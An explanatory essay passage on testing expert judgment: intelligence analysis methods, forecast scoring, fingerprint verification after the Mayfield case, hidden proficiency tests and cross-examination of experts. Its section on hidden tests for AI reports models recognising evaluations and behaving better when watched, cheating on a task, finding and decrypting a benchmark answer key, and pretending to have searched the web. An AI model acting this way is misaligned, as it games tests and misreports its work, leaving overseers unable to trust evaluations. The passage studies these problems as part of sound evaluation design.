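The result still depends on who fills in the matrix. In 2002 analysts explained the wall as an Iraqi deception and took the failed searches as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. If they had therefore rated both items as neutral for the first hypothesis, its total would have risen from −3 to 0, and the method would have supported the conclusion that the laboratories existed.

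Counting only negative ratings also discards useful information. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, suggest that the rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that evidence can refute a universal claim, as a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but can never prove one. But most intelligence questions are about particular events, and a single fact rarely settles them.

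In their example, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B first because B's only negative rating is −1, while A's is −2. But suppose each of the first four facts is twice as probable if A is true as if B is true, and the fifth is four times as probable if B is true. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, the first four favour A by 16 to 1, and the fifth reduces this to 4 to 1, so the evidence as a whole still favours A.

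### Testing the method on analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly chose half to receive ACH training and use the method, while the others worked as they liked. Every analyst estimated how likely a detained man was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

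Analysts who used ACH gave probabilities that were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that ACH made them less accurate, but it gives no sign of the promised improvement. ACH didn't help them rank the tribes either, though it did help them recognise which characteristics were most informative. Their ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 in the other group, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

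The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Their total averaged 154% in the group without ACH and 177% in the group with it.

This error is easy to correct afterwards. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and the closest set of figures that adds up to 100% is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Adjusting every analyst's figures this way reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining just two or three analysts' figures.

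The 61% figure exaggerates how much the group knew. Mandel and colleagues found that adjusting and averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, because the process removes extreme answers. Copying each tribe's share of the population from the question (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) would have given an average error of 9.5 points, almost as low as the 50 analysts' combined answer, but would have ranked the wrong tribe as most likely. Averaging more analysts' answers steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts' answers contained some shared insight.

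### Later tests and the case for ACH

Dhami, Belton and Mandel reported in 2019 that analysts using ACH were less likely to take account of the tribes' shares of the population. They analysed the same 50 people as the earlier study, so their finding helps explain its result but does not replicate it. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe two tests with other participants. In 2019 Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In 2020 Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin had volunteers judge probabilities before and after using the method. The volunteers' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a control group, and their probabilities became less consistent. They also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, much as analysts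 in 2002 took several reports about mobile laboratories for broad support.

Real analysts don't receive exact percentages from perfectly reliable sources, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates a more realistic task. The participants decided whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence used vague terms such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. Participants who used ACH did no better than those who didn't on any of several tests of consistency. These cases had no correct probabilities, so the experiment could not measure accuracy directly. The participants were also not analysts.

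Heuer claimed only that such techniques would probably help and would almost certainly do no harm. The experiments give reason to doubt both claims. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies adopted their methods on the authority of respected insiders, without systematic testing. ACH may also be less necessary than its supporters believe. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* notes that earlier experiments found little evidence of confirmation bias in British analysts.

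A better argument for ACH is that it puts an analyst's reasoning on paper. A reviewer of the Curveball matrix could have asked why someone had rated the wall as neutral. ACH might also help analysts keep track of large amounts of evidence, which is when US guidance recommends it. The experiments didn't test this, because they used small, self-contained problems. Neither benefit requires anyone to trust the totals, so an agency could keep the matrix as a record for reviewers and estimate the probabilities another way.

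### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Reviewers can judge an analyst by the reasoning in a report or by whether the forecasts come true. Checking forecasts against outcomes makes Goldman's track record measurable, but only if the forecasts are definite. An assessment that Iraq "could" produce weapons is compatible with any outcome, whereas one that calls an event "likely" by a certain date commits its author to a probability of 55–80%.

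The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, and reports 70%, has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 90% worsens it to 0.25, and reporting 100% worsens it to 0.30, because the larger penalty when the event doesn't happen outweighs the gain when it does.

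To score well, forecasters need to be calibrated and also give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. If 30% of the events in a set of questions occur, a person who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't show which events are more likely.

In 2014 Mandel and Barnes published an evaluation of strategic forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. According to Mandel and colleagues, the analysts were underconfident, and making their probabilities more extreme would have removed much of this bias. For example, if events an agency calls 75% likely happen 90% of the time, the agency could raise such forecasts to 90% before sending them out. The adjustment needs a long record of past forecasts, and it assumes that the analysts' habits and the difficulty of the questions stay the same.

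Analysts can be underconfident on average and still be badly overconfident on an important question, as they were with Curveball. An average score would not have shown that the case for the laboratories depended on one man.

### Professional forecasters and AI systems

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run regular contests between people and AI systems since 2024. According to its analysis of the spring 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters and many automated forecasters, or bots, gave probabilities on questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, then combined each team's answers, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. It then compared the two teams with a single score. Zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the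 professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals have lost the large lead they held in mid-2025, though this doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

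In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Teamwork brought the bots closer to the professionals. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

Adding more bots did not keep improving the forecasts. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but weak forecasters add errors, and systems built on the same model may make the same ones. The developer of one successful bot in the spring contest included the model Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models.

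These questions differ from an intelligence agency's because nobody publishes false Tesla delivery figures to mislead a forecaster, whereas Curveball lied to the people who questioned him. A good record on public events is therefore weak evidence that a system would recognise an invented source.

### AI drafts at the CIA

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced in a speech on April 9, 2026 that the agency had used AI to write a complete intelligence report (GovExec, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The agency plans to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). Ellis said these tools will help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts" (Defense One, 2026). He also said that people would continue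 to make the important decisions (The Decoder, *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*).

The division may be hard to maintain because a key judgment is a report's main conclusion. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft no longer comes to the evidence with an open question, and may find it harder to think of an alternative. The radiologists who saw an AI system's marks before finishing their own reading were in a similar position.

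In June 2026 a researcher at the US National Intelligence University warned that analysts may give too much weight to AI text because it sounds authoritative. She proposed that analysts mark what AI contributed and record their prompts. She also recommended using several models, training analysts to challenge AI output, requiring dissent and alternative analysis, and keeping logs so that reviewers can trace a mistaken judgment. These are her own views, not government policy.

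Much of Directive 203 can apply to an AI draft unchanged. "Likely" can mean 55–80% whether a person or an AI writes it, and a reviewer can check whether the draft considers alternatives, separates evidence from assumptions and explains changes from earlier judgments. The reviewer can also open the cited reports and count the people they come from, which would have exposed the weakness of the 2002 estimate. But a language model can supply the required phrases for almost any conclusion, so following the format is weak evidence of careful analysis. If a second AI system grades the draft, its approval may add little unless it also reads the sources.

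The directive lets analysts base their confidence partly on their understanding of the topic. Its rule on confidence levels needs an addition for AI systems, whose "high confidence" should carry weight only after someone has compared many such statements with what turned out to be true. Reviewers also shouldn't treat a system's explanation of how it reached a judgment as proof that it used the evidence that way.

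Rules about sources also need to cover information the system could not access. Some of the warnings about Curveball were in operational messages that the CIA did not share with analysts elsewhere, and one came up over lunch. An AI system given only the distributed reports would have had almost 100 detailed accounts and few of the reasons to doubt them. A draft should state which records the system searched and which it could not access, and a person should ask the collectors about any source on whom a major judgment depends.

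The directive's protection against political pressure relies on analysts to report it, which they can do confidentially to an independent official, the analytic ombuds. An agency cannot count on an AI system to complain when a manager keeps changing the prompt until the draft supports a preferred policy. The ombuds could discover this if the agency saved the prompts and rejected drafts.

Forecast scoring needs the least adaptation, and it is easier with AI because a system can answer thousands of questions. The scores apply only to the version and instructions that the agency tested. The agency could also test how the system handles deception by placing an invented informant among genuine ones in a test file, as the *BMJ* planted errors in manuscripts, and measuring how often the system flags the invented one.

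## Fingerprint laboratories, blind verification and hidden tests

Intelligence forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but mistaken fingerprint matches rarely come to light. If an examiner names the wrong person and a jury convicts, the conviction seems to confirm the match. Laboratories therefore rely on a second examiner to catch mistakes, and on test prints from known fingers to learn how often examiners make them.

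A latent print, the mark a finger leaves on an object, is often smudged or incomplete. Examiners compare it with an exemplar, a clear print from a known person. American laboratories generally use ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. An examiner analyses the latent print, noting features such as points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and then looks for the same features in the exemplar. The examiner may conclude that the prints come from the same finger (an identification) or from different fingers (an exclusion), or find the evidence inconclusive. A second examiner then verifies the conclusion.

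### The Mayfield case

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police recovered a plastic bag from a van and sent the FBI images of the fingerprints on it. An FBI examiner named Green encoded seven features of one print and searched a database covering more than 47 million people. The search returned a list of candidates that included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On March 19 Green declared that the print matched Mayfield's, John Massey verified the match, and their unit chief, Wieners, agreed.

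The Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Justice (DOJ), reconstructed the case in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and learned that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory did not re-examine the print. Instead, Wieners flew to Madrid to argue for the match.

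On May 6, after reporters began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed independent examiner, also attributed the print to him. Then, on May 19, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went free the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

The Spanish police's disagreement was therefore not enough to correct the error. Mayfield was arrested more than three weeks after their negative report, and the FBI withdrew its identification only when it could compare the print with another man's fingerprint. The report's chapter on the causes, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, attributes the error to the similarity of the two men's prints and the laboratory's belief that its examiners and methods were infallible. The examiners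 did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match. But Wieners admitted that they might have looked again more sceptically, and caught the error, if they had matched the print to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

### Why the other examiners agreed

Green had marked 15 features that the latent print seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten of them later helped other FBI examiners identify Daoud, so the resemblance was real. The computer search had also made such a resemblance more likely, because the software finds the closest prints in the database, including those of people who never touched the object. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 of them and all but one had begun with a computer search.

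The other five features did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred spots that Green marked as features only after he had seen Mayfield's exemplar and knew what to look for. He also had to explain why the upper left of the latent print did not match Mayfield's, and the laboratory decided that this part came from a separate touch, possibly by somebody else.

Massey, the verifier, knew that Green had already declared a match. Massey was a retired FBI examiner working on contract, with no need to please Green, and he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. But he declined to be interviewed and left no notes, so the Inspector General could not establish whether Green's conclusion had influenced him.

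The Inspector General thought it significant that Moses made the same mistake even though he had no FBI colleagues to offend. But Moses also knew the FBI's answer, and in a later talk he recalled the point at which his "mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error shows that working outside the FBI doesn't by itself prevent such a mistake, but an examiner who had never heard the FBI's conclusion might have decided differently. Wieners, who was not a formal verifier and had only reviewed Green and Massey's results, said that his respect for them had biased him.

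FBI examiners told the Inspector General that verifiers rarely declined to confirm an identification. Any disagreement had to go to a supervisor or unit chief, and Wieners had not received one since taking charge in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Disagreements may have been rare because first examiners were careful, knowing their work would be checked, but verifiers may also have been missing almost all the errors.

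### How blind verification works

In blind verification, the second examiner receives the latent print and the exemplar but not the first examiner's conclusion, notes or marks. The second examiner should also not know about a confession or a suspect's criminal record, because either could suggest the answer but neither is information about the ridges. Both examiners should record the features of the latent print before they see the exemplar, so that a reviewer can tell which features they added afterwards. After the error, the FBI convened a panel of seven outside experts, which recommended blind verification and fuller notes.

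Misleading context can lead fingerprint examiners to reverse their own conclusions. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five experienced examiners each a pair of prints that the examiner had identified as a match in real casework years before, and told them it was the pair the FBI had mistakenly matched in the Mayfield case. Only one stood by the identification, while three now said the prints did not match and one could not decide. Five people are too few to measure how common such reversals are, and a verifier who knows only a colleague's conclusion receives a weaker hint. In mammography, second readers who could see a colleague's decision to recall a patient were only slightly more likely to agree with it.

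If the two examiners disagree, the laboratory should keep both original conclusions as well as the final one. Otherwise, if they settle the dispute in conversation, the file will look unanimous, and nobody can count how often verification changes a result. A disagreement does not prove that either examiner was careless. The *Standard for the Definition and Measurement of Rates of Errors* (2012), from SWGFAST, which set standards for the profession, covers "non-consensus decisions" as well as errors.

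Blind verification takes more work than just hiding the first examiner's conclusion. If a laboratory makes 1,000 comparisons a month and sends only the 300 that end in an identification for verification, the verifier can guess that the first examiner called each one an identification. Mixing in 300 exclusions and inconclusive results prevents this but doubles the number of verifications, and each takes longer because the verifier starts the analysis from nothing instead of following a colleague's marks. A laboratory with a backlog may reasonably reserve the procedure for poor prints, database matches and cases with no other evidence, all of which describe the Madrid print.

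### Error rates from prints of known origin

To measure errors, researchers collect prints from known fingers and ask examiners to compare them. The best-known study of this kind is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, two of whom worked for the FBI Laboratory. They gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. To make the test hard, they used database searches to find known prints that resembled latent prints from other people. The table covers the 10,052 comparisons in which the examiner thought the latent print was good enough for an identification.

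| Examiner's conclusion | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 3,663 | 6 |
| Exclusion | 450 | 3,622 |
| Inconclusive | 1,856 | 455 |
| Total | 5,969 | 4,083 |

Six of the 4,083 comparisons of different fingers ended in a false identification, a false positive rate of 0.1%. The false negative rate, the share of matching prints that examiners wrongly excluded, was 7.5%. Five examiners made the six false identifications, whereas 85% of examiners made at least one false exclusion. A profession that feared accusing the innocent more than missing the guilty would produce this imbalance. But many laboratories verified exclusions less routinely than identifications, so the more common error was also checked less.

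An average of 23 examiners judged each pair of prints, and no two examiners made the same false identification. An independent second examination would therefore have caught all six errors. Four experienced examiners misidentified the Madrid print, perhaps because it was exceptionally confusing, but the last three also knew that somebody had already declared a match.

Seventy-two examiners judged some of the same pairs again about seven months later. They repeated none of the four false identifications but 30% of the false exclusions, four times the overall rate of false exclusions, so some pairs were persistently misleading. They also repeated only 89% of their identifications, mostly changing the others to inconclusive. If examiners change their own judgments this often, an FBI unit that made thousands of identifications without one formal dispute was probably not getting independent second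 opinions, although the prints in the test were difficult and colleagues in a laboratory may settle disputes informally.

In another study, which tested 109 American examiners with 80 latent prints, the false positive rate was 3.0%. The researchers thought most of these errors might be clerical, such as recording the wrong finger, but a clerical error can still send police to the wrong person. Verification reduced the false positive rate to zero and the false negative rate from 7.5% to 2.9%. Hicklin and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners on pairs of prints from searches of the FBI's current database. When the prints came from different fingers, 0.2% of the examiners' answers were false identifications, and one examiner made most of those.

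The chance that a particular identification is wrong also depends on how many of the pairs examiners see really match, so none of these percentages is that chance. At the rates in the 2011 study, examiners who compared 500 matching and 500 non-matching pairs would make about 307 correct identifications and one false one. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs matched, they would make about six correct identifications and one or two false ones, so roughly a fifth of their identifications would be wrong. A database search is closer to the second example, because it returns a list of similar prints, at most one of which is from the true source.

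### How to count inconclusive answers

The 2011 study did not count any inconclusive answer as an error. Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, object that an inconclusive answer is a mistake when the prints contain enough information for a decision. They add that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" on every difficult comparison will have a very low error rate. Defenders of the usual method reply that "inconclusive" makes no claim about whose finger left the print, so it cannot be false. Knowing the true source does not settle the argument, because it doesn't show whether a smudged print contained enough detail to identify whose it was.

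The choice has much more effect on some figures than on others, as the results of the 2011 study show.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 0.15% | 7.5% |
| Leave them out | 0.17% | 10.9% |
| Count them as errors | 11.3% | 38.6% |

The last row counts "I can't tell" as equivalent to accusing an innocent person, which is hard to defend. Leaving out inconclusive answers barely changes the false positive rate in this study. But for a detective who needs to know how often examiners fail to recognise a true match, the relevant rate is 38.6%, because an inconclusive answer loses the lead just as an exclusion does. Publishing all six counts, as in the earlier table, lets readers calculate the rate they need.

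The dispute also affects how far these studies apply to casework. Volunteers who know that researchers are scoring them can choose "inconclusive" without penalty, while in a real case they may feel pressure to give the police an answer.

### Announced tests and hidden ones

Accredited laboratories must give their examiners regular proficiency tests. A supplier mails a set of prints, and the examiners know it is a test, so they may take more time than usual or ask a colleague for help. The tests may also be easier than casework. The president of Collaborative Testing Services, a leading supplier, has said that "easy tests are favored by the community", which is understandable when a failure can threaten an examiner's career.

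A hidden test looks like an ordinary case. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves the city's police, began using such tests in 2015 and now uses them in several departments, including toxicology and firearms. Staff in its quality division prepare evidence for which they know the correct answer, package it as police would and submit it through the normal channels. The tests are easier to hide because a separate division handles requests from the police, so an examiner would not normally telephone the detective and discover that the case does not exist.

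Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the center submitted 973 hidden samples across these departments between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and identified 51 of them (about 6%) as tests. Some analysts may have had suspicions they did not mention, but the disguise seems to have worked in most cases.

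*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (2021), by Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, reports how the center's examiners handled 376 latent prints in 144 hidden cases over about two and a half years. The examiners made no false identifications, but when the true source was in the database, only 41.7% of searches returned a list of candidates that included that person. The hidden cases revealed this because they tested everything from the receipt of the evidence to the final report, whereas an announced test that supplies both the latent print and the suspects' exemplars begins after the search.

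These numbers are small for measuring rare errors. If a laboratory finds no errors in *n* independent tests, it can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Not all 376 prints gave examiners an opportunity for a false identification, but even if they had, the rate could still be as high as 0.8%, several times the false positive rate in the 2011 study.

### Hidden tests for AI

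Known-answer cases are much easier to use with AI. A company can add them to a system's workload, change one detail at a time and repeat each case thousands of times, as long as the system keeps no memory between runs. By the same rule, 3,000 independent tests without an error would put the error rate below 0.1%. But that limit applies to ordinary work only if the system behaves the same way there as it does in tests.

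Current models are very good at telling evaluations from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed transcripts of work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The model labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from six kinds of standard test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

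Suppose that a model could spot 98.9% of its tests while working on them, and was more careful when it did. Only about 33 of 3,000 flawless results would then show how it behaves when it hasn't spotted a test, so its error rate in ordinary work could be as high as 9%. This assumption is pessimistic, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs designed to reveal scheming and 1.2% of those designed to reveal cheating.

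Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to the newer model's November 2026 system card (relayed by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

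Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the description was correct and lowering it if it was wrong.

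Testers fear that models will behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found this effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The task offered a tempting way to cheat, which the model took in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. The result is also compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line partly revealed what the test measured.

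A model that recognises a test can sometimes find the answers too, which a fingerprint examiner could do only by stealing them from the quality division. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answer key.

### Disguising a test from a model

The Houston center gets realistic cases by sending invented evidence through its real procedures. Williams and colleagues similarly built test cases from real conversations between users and an earlier model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real use.

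The replays also predicted behaviour after release. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of the cases that the researchers could compare with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. The prompts were right in 54%. But the replays greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It did so 21 times as often as predicted.

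Replayed conversations are realistic but have no answer key. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to grade the replies, which works for visible misconduct but may miss a fluent error that the grader would also have made. An organisation can get both realism and a known answer by replaying old cases whose outcome it has since learned, such as mammograms from women with several years of follow-up, or by planting one error in a genuine file.

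The organisation should then check that its test cases pass as real ones, for example by giving another copy of the model a mixture of both and asking which are which. If the copy does no better than chance, the model under test is unlikely to notice a difference. Tasks that need tools are harder to disguise, because the tools must also give believable responses. In Williams and colleagues' experiments with programming tasks, a model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first it was wrong only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave their simulator the original conversation, the matching code and other information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A newer model may notice clues that this one missed, so the organisation would need to repeat the check with each release.

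## Cross-examination of expert witnesses and the problem of AI evidence

A laboratory can test the same examiner hundreds of times, but jurors usually hear an expert in only one case and may never learn whether the expert was right. American courts rely mostly on the opposing side to find mistakes. That side's lawyer sees the expert's conclusions before trial and can ask questions that the expert must answer under oath.

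### Disclosure and the judge's test

In a federal civil case, a hired expert first writes and signs a report that goes to the other side. It must contain every opinion the expert will give, the reasons for each, and the data the expert considered. It must also list the expert's qualifications, publications from the past ten years, court testimony from the past four years, and pay. The opposing lawyer can then question the expert under oath before trial, at a deposition, and hire a second expert to look for faults. Federal criminal cases require similar disclosure but seldom include a deposition. Neither side can normally demand the other's draft reports, so the opponent may never learn that an expert deleted a doubt from an early draft.

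The judge then decides whether the jury may hear the expert. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to assess whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. It suggested they ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been through peer review and publication, what its error rate is, whether any standards govern its use, and whether other scientists generally accept it. General acceptance had previously been the main test, and some states still use it.

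A judge who asks whether a method has been tested and how often it errs is led to existing checks of whether it gives correct answers, such as the fingerprint studies that used prints of known origin. Asking about peer review and acceptance in the field tells the judge less, because referees miss many errors and a whole field can share a mistake.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence turns these ideas into requirements. Since an amendment in December 2023, the side offering an expert must show that each of the following is more likely than not:

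- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- the expert used reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The standard of proof was not new, but the old text of the rule did not state it. According to Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). For example, a judge who thought an expert's method had a 40% chance of being reliable might once have admitted the testimony and let the jurors decide how much it was worth. The amended text makes clear that the judge must exclude it.

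The amendment also addresses overconfidence. A forensic examiner can use a sound method and still overstate the result. Under the official note on the amendment, forensic examiners should avoid claiming absolute certainty if their method is subjective. A fingerprint examiner, for example, should not tell jurors that a mistake is impossible.

Many weak opinions still meet these requirements. The *Daubert* decision left "shaky but admissible" evidence to cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions to the jury.

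### An invented cross-examination

Suppose a homeowner sues the maker of an electric heater, and a fire investigator testifies for the homeowner that the heater started a fire. The company's lawyer might ask these questions.

| Question | Answer | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Did you examine the wiring in the wall behind the heater? | No. A contractor had removed it before I arrived. | Content check (data) |
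| You tested twelve heaters of this model. How many caught fire? | Three. | Content check (method) |
| How many of those three had a working thermostat? | None. I had disconnected it. | Content check (method) |
| Did you testify in 2022 that burn patterns cannot show where a fire began once the whole room has ignited? | Yes. | Personal signal (earlier statement) |
| Did this whole room ignite? | Yes. | Content check (method) |
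| How much have the homeowner's lawyers paid you since 2022? | About $410,000. | Personal signal (fees) |

On its own, the investigator's 2022 testimony shows only that he may be inconsistent. The lawyer uses it to test his opinion by asking about this room, because if he was right in 2022, the burn patterns cannot support his conclusion now.

The lawyer could find the fees in the investigator's disclosure, and nearly every hired expert charges fees. But it took someone who understood heaters to see from the test records that the thermostats were disconnected. A lawyer without technical help will therefore tend to ask about money and past cases, which may make jurors doubt a sound expert as much as a mistaken one.

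Content checks can raise false alarms too. After the cross-examination, the homeowner's lawyer may question the investigator again, and the investigator might explain that he disconnected the thermostats because the one in the burned house had failed. The tests would then match the facts of the case, and the company's lawyer would have cast doubt on good work. Because their job is to win, cross-examiners have no duty to point this out.

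### Experiments with judges and mock jurors

Psychologists test these safeguards by giving people the same case with either a sound expert study or a flawed one. If cross-examination works, it should lower trust in the flawed study but not in the sound one. If trust in both falls equally, people have become more sceptical but no better at recognising errors.

Chorn and Kovera published two such experiments in 2019 on a psychological test that an expert had used. They varied the test's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) and its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). In the first, 111 judges and 95 attorneys were insensitive to most of the flaws. In the second, 192 mock jurors did no better, even when the cross-examination was scientifically informed.

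The results for the legal professionals matter more than those for the jurors. An attorney who misses a flaw won't ask about it, and a judge who misses it won't exclude the testimony, so the jurors may never hear about the flaw. Attorneys, judges and jurors tend to miss the same flaws because they all lack the same training.

A second expert has the training to judge the first expert's methods, but jurors must then decide which expert to believe. Levett and Kovera (2008) varied the quality of a defence expert's research in a written trial transcript. Some mock jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the defence expert's methods. The prosecution expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but not more sensitive to the flaws in the research. Jurors returned more guilty verdicts when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not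 that expert addressed the methods. In a real trial, this effect would hurt defendants whether their expert's research was sound or flawed.

Austin and Kovera (2015) tested a different flaw, a missing control group, and got a more favourable result. Cross-examination that explained the problem helped mock jurors take it into account. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover after a treatment. A lawyer can ask how many would have recovered without it, and jurors need no statistics to see that the expert cannot answer. It is harder to explain in a few questions why a test's reliability is too low. This may explain why the two sets of results differ, though the experiments also used different cases and materials.

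In 2019 Thompson and Scurich tested questions about bias on people who had come to a county courthouse for jury service. The main prosecution witness in their invented case was a dentist who compared a bite mark with the defendant's teeth. Jurors found him less credible and were less likely to convict when he admitted that his interpretation was subjective, and also when he admitted knowing facts about the case that could have biased him. Questions that draw out these admissions are content checks, because they concern how he reached his conclusion. Nobody asked the FBI's fingerprint verifiers similar questions before Brandon Mayfield's arrest. Thompson and Scurich suggest that blinding examiners would protect them from such questions.

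Jurors had good reason to doubt the dentist, because bite-mark comparison has little scientific support. But an expert who knows too much about a case may still be right. The experiment shows that jurors respond to evidence of possible bias, but it doesn't show that they can tell when bias has caused an error.

Together, these experiments suggest that cross-examination can make jurors aware of a flaw if the lawyer already knows about it and can explain it simply. They give no reason to expect cross-examination to uncover errors that both lawyers have missed.

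### What mock trials leave out

A mock juror typically reads a summary or transcript and answers questions alone. Real jurors may listen for days, discuss the evidence with one another, and know that somebody's liberty or money depends on their verdict. They also see the expert testify, and the expert's manner could mislead them. These differences could make real jurors better or worse at judging experts, so the experiments cannot establish how often real jurors catch an expert's errors.

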